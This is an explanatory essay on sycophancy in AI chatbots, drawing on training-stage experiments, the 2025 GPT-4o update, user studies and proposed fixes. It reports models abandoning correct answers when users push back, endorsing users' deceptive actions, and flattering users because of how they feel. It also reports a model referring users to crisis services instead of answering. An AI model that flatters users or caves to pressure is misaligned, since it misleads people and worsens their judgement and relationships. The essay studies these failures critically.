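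To separate the two explanations, researchers could have people rate how definite each rewritten reply is, then train a model only on warm replies that are as definite as the originals. If the model still agreed too easily with sad users, the human habit would be the better explanation.

### Two ways of giving in

The Oxford test put the user's belief in the same message as the question, but a user can also object after the model has answered. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of small open models, from base models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. They found that models become prone to giving in to these two kinds of pressure at different stages of training.

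They measured how firmly a model held its answer before anyone suggested another:

firmness = ln(probability of its own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

The "push" is how much the suggestion reduces a model's firmness, and the model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the firmness. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 20%, while another gives them 95% and 1%. Their firmness is 1.10 and 4.55. A push of 2 would change the first model's answer but not the second's, even though the suggestion influenced both equally. A model can therefore score well on a sycophancy test just because it is more confident. Post-training made all of these models firmer.

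The base models already deferred to claims in the question. A professor's opinion influenced them more than that of a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time", which is a sensible use of evidence rather than flattery. Other results are harder to defend. A user who insisted on an answer influenced the models more than a professor who stated one, and mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's statement.

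Models' tendency to abandon an answer when a user objects came mostly from post-training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept a correct answer. Post-trained models abandoned more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. If the user named an alternative in the objection, post-trained models switched to it 61% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence was included with the original question.

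This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether sycophancy starts in pretraining or later. It also gives some support to the idea that the warm models drew on something learned from human text, because the Oxford test measured the kind of deference that base models already show. But Yao and colleagues studied only short factual answers, so their experiment can't show whether a base model goes easier on someone who is sad.

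### Approval as a training signal

Developers also train models to give replies that people approve of, and people tend to approve of agreement. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined the human comparisons used in preference training and found that labellers were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one. This can happen even when a labeller doesn't want flattery, because she may not know the right answer and the reply that agrees with the user sounds reasonable.

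Preference training can make a model cave in less often. In Tülu-3, one of the model families that Yao and colleagues tested, the version trained only on example replies caved in most often, and preference training then reduced the problem. But in OLMo-2, another family they tested, caving in increased at each stage of post-training.

The clearest case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". Most of these are failures of emotional support, in which the model agreed with users because of how they felt.

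According to passages quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including the extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.4 on expected user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a fraction w of the total, then:

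total reward = (1 − w) × main reward + w × user rating

| Weight of user ratings (w) | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 0.375 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The main reward is still higher for candour in every row, but training favours flattery once the weight exceeds 0.375. A developer who raised the weight gradually might see nothing wrong until it passed that threshold.

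*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because trials with users had gone well. Like the thumbs-up ratings, those trials recorded only what people liked at the time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone who gets enthusiastic support for quitting her job may click the thumbs-up that evening and regret quitting a month later, but her rating won't reflect that regret.

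### What flattering replies do to people

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first released as a preprint in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also tested the effects on users in two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

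The conciliatory systems were meant to have the opposite effect. If the woman whose mother is in hospital complains that her brother never visits, a sycophantic chatbot may comfort her but leave her and her brother further apart. However, the experiment recorded what people said they would do, and some may have tried to make up anyway.

*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbot and considered it unbiased. It also led them to rate themselves higher on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

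Rathje and colleagues then separated the effects of validation from those of one-sided facts. The one-sided facts made people more extreme and certain, while the validation made the conversation enjoyable. This suggests that a chatbot could keep much of what people like about agreeable replies while giving them a fair account of the facts. The conversations were about politics, though, and someone who asks a chatbot whether to forgive her sister has fewer facts to check the answer against.

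### Keeping the warmth

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users adjust how ChatGPT behaves. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than clicks, but it is harder to measure. People can also be satisfied for years with a friend who always agrees with them. Experts told Fortune (2025) that targeted fixes might bring small improvements, but that a full solution would need larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

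Making a model less warm also has a downside for companies. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5, users complained that it was too cold compared with GPT-4o, and the company made it friendlier. Some of those users may have missed the flattery and others the kindness, but the company can't tell which from a complaint about coldness.

Shi and colleagues used varied-tone training to try to make models warm where warmth is useful. Their training replies were direct for mathematics, logic and law, professional for medicine and safety, firm where users tend to invite agreement, and warm for emotional support. On the sycophancy test, Llama's share of answers that resisted the user's view rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, a large relative improvement, but the model still sided with the user about 90% of the time. Prompting didn't solve the problem either. With the best of the eight prompts they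 tried, GPT-4o-mini gave sycophantic answers 89% of the time and Llama 77%.

These percentages come from a test that makes the model choose between two answers to a question of opinion, so they don't mean that a chatbot agrees with nine out of ten things people tell it. The models scored for sycophancy here all date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores don't measure how often a current assistant gives in.

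Another weakness of sorting by subject, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge, is that real messages often mix subjects. A frightened person who asks whether her mother's medicine is safe needs both a precise answer and some kindness. When the researchers wrapped medical reasoning questions in emotional remarks, base Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering. Yet the same kind of remarks made all the models they tested more honest under pressure, so emotional messages don't always lead a model to give in.

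Other proposals aim to keep every reply warm while also training for honesty. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding both together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training also made models easier to talk into harmful answers, and proposes pairing disagreeable users with warm, calming replies in the training data. In ordinary training examples, the user is often pleasant, so the assistant has little to resist. Examples with difficult users could teach a model to stay kind without giving in.

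Simply turning down the warmth isn't enough, because steering Claude away from the "loving" vector made it harsher as well as less sycophantic.

### Validating a feeling without endorsing a belief

Validation becomes sycophancy when the reply also accepts an unsupported belief behind the feeling, or a bad plan that follows from it. For example, the woman whose mother is in hospital might write, "Our row put her there. I'm going to stay away so I don't make her worse."

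A sycophantic reply might be, "It's so loving of you to put her first. Giving her some space sounds like the right decision." This is warm and responds to what she said, but it also accepts that the argument caused the illness and approves of a plan that could leave her mother alone on the ward.

This reply validates only the feeling:

"It must be horrible to have shouted at her and then heard she was in hospital. I can see why you keep connecting the two. I don't know whether the row had anything to do with it, but the ward staff can tell you what happened. I hope you'll ask them before you decide to stay away. She may be hoping you'll come."

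In the first two sentences, the chatbot says that her guilt is understandable without saying that she deserves it. "What you're feeling is completely valid" is less clear, because someone who feels guilty could take it to mean that she is guilty. In the third sentence, the chatbot declines to endorse her belief. It also avoids the opposite mistake of comforting her with a promise that the argument did no harm, which it can't know. In the last two sentences, it questions the plan and gives her a reason to change it.

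If a doctor had asked the family not to visit until the morning, staying away tonight would be sensible. The reply's sentences about her guilt could stay the same, but its advice would have to change. Still telling her to question the plan would be as careless as approving of everything.
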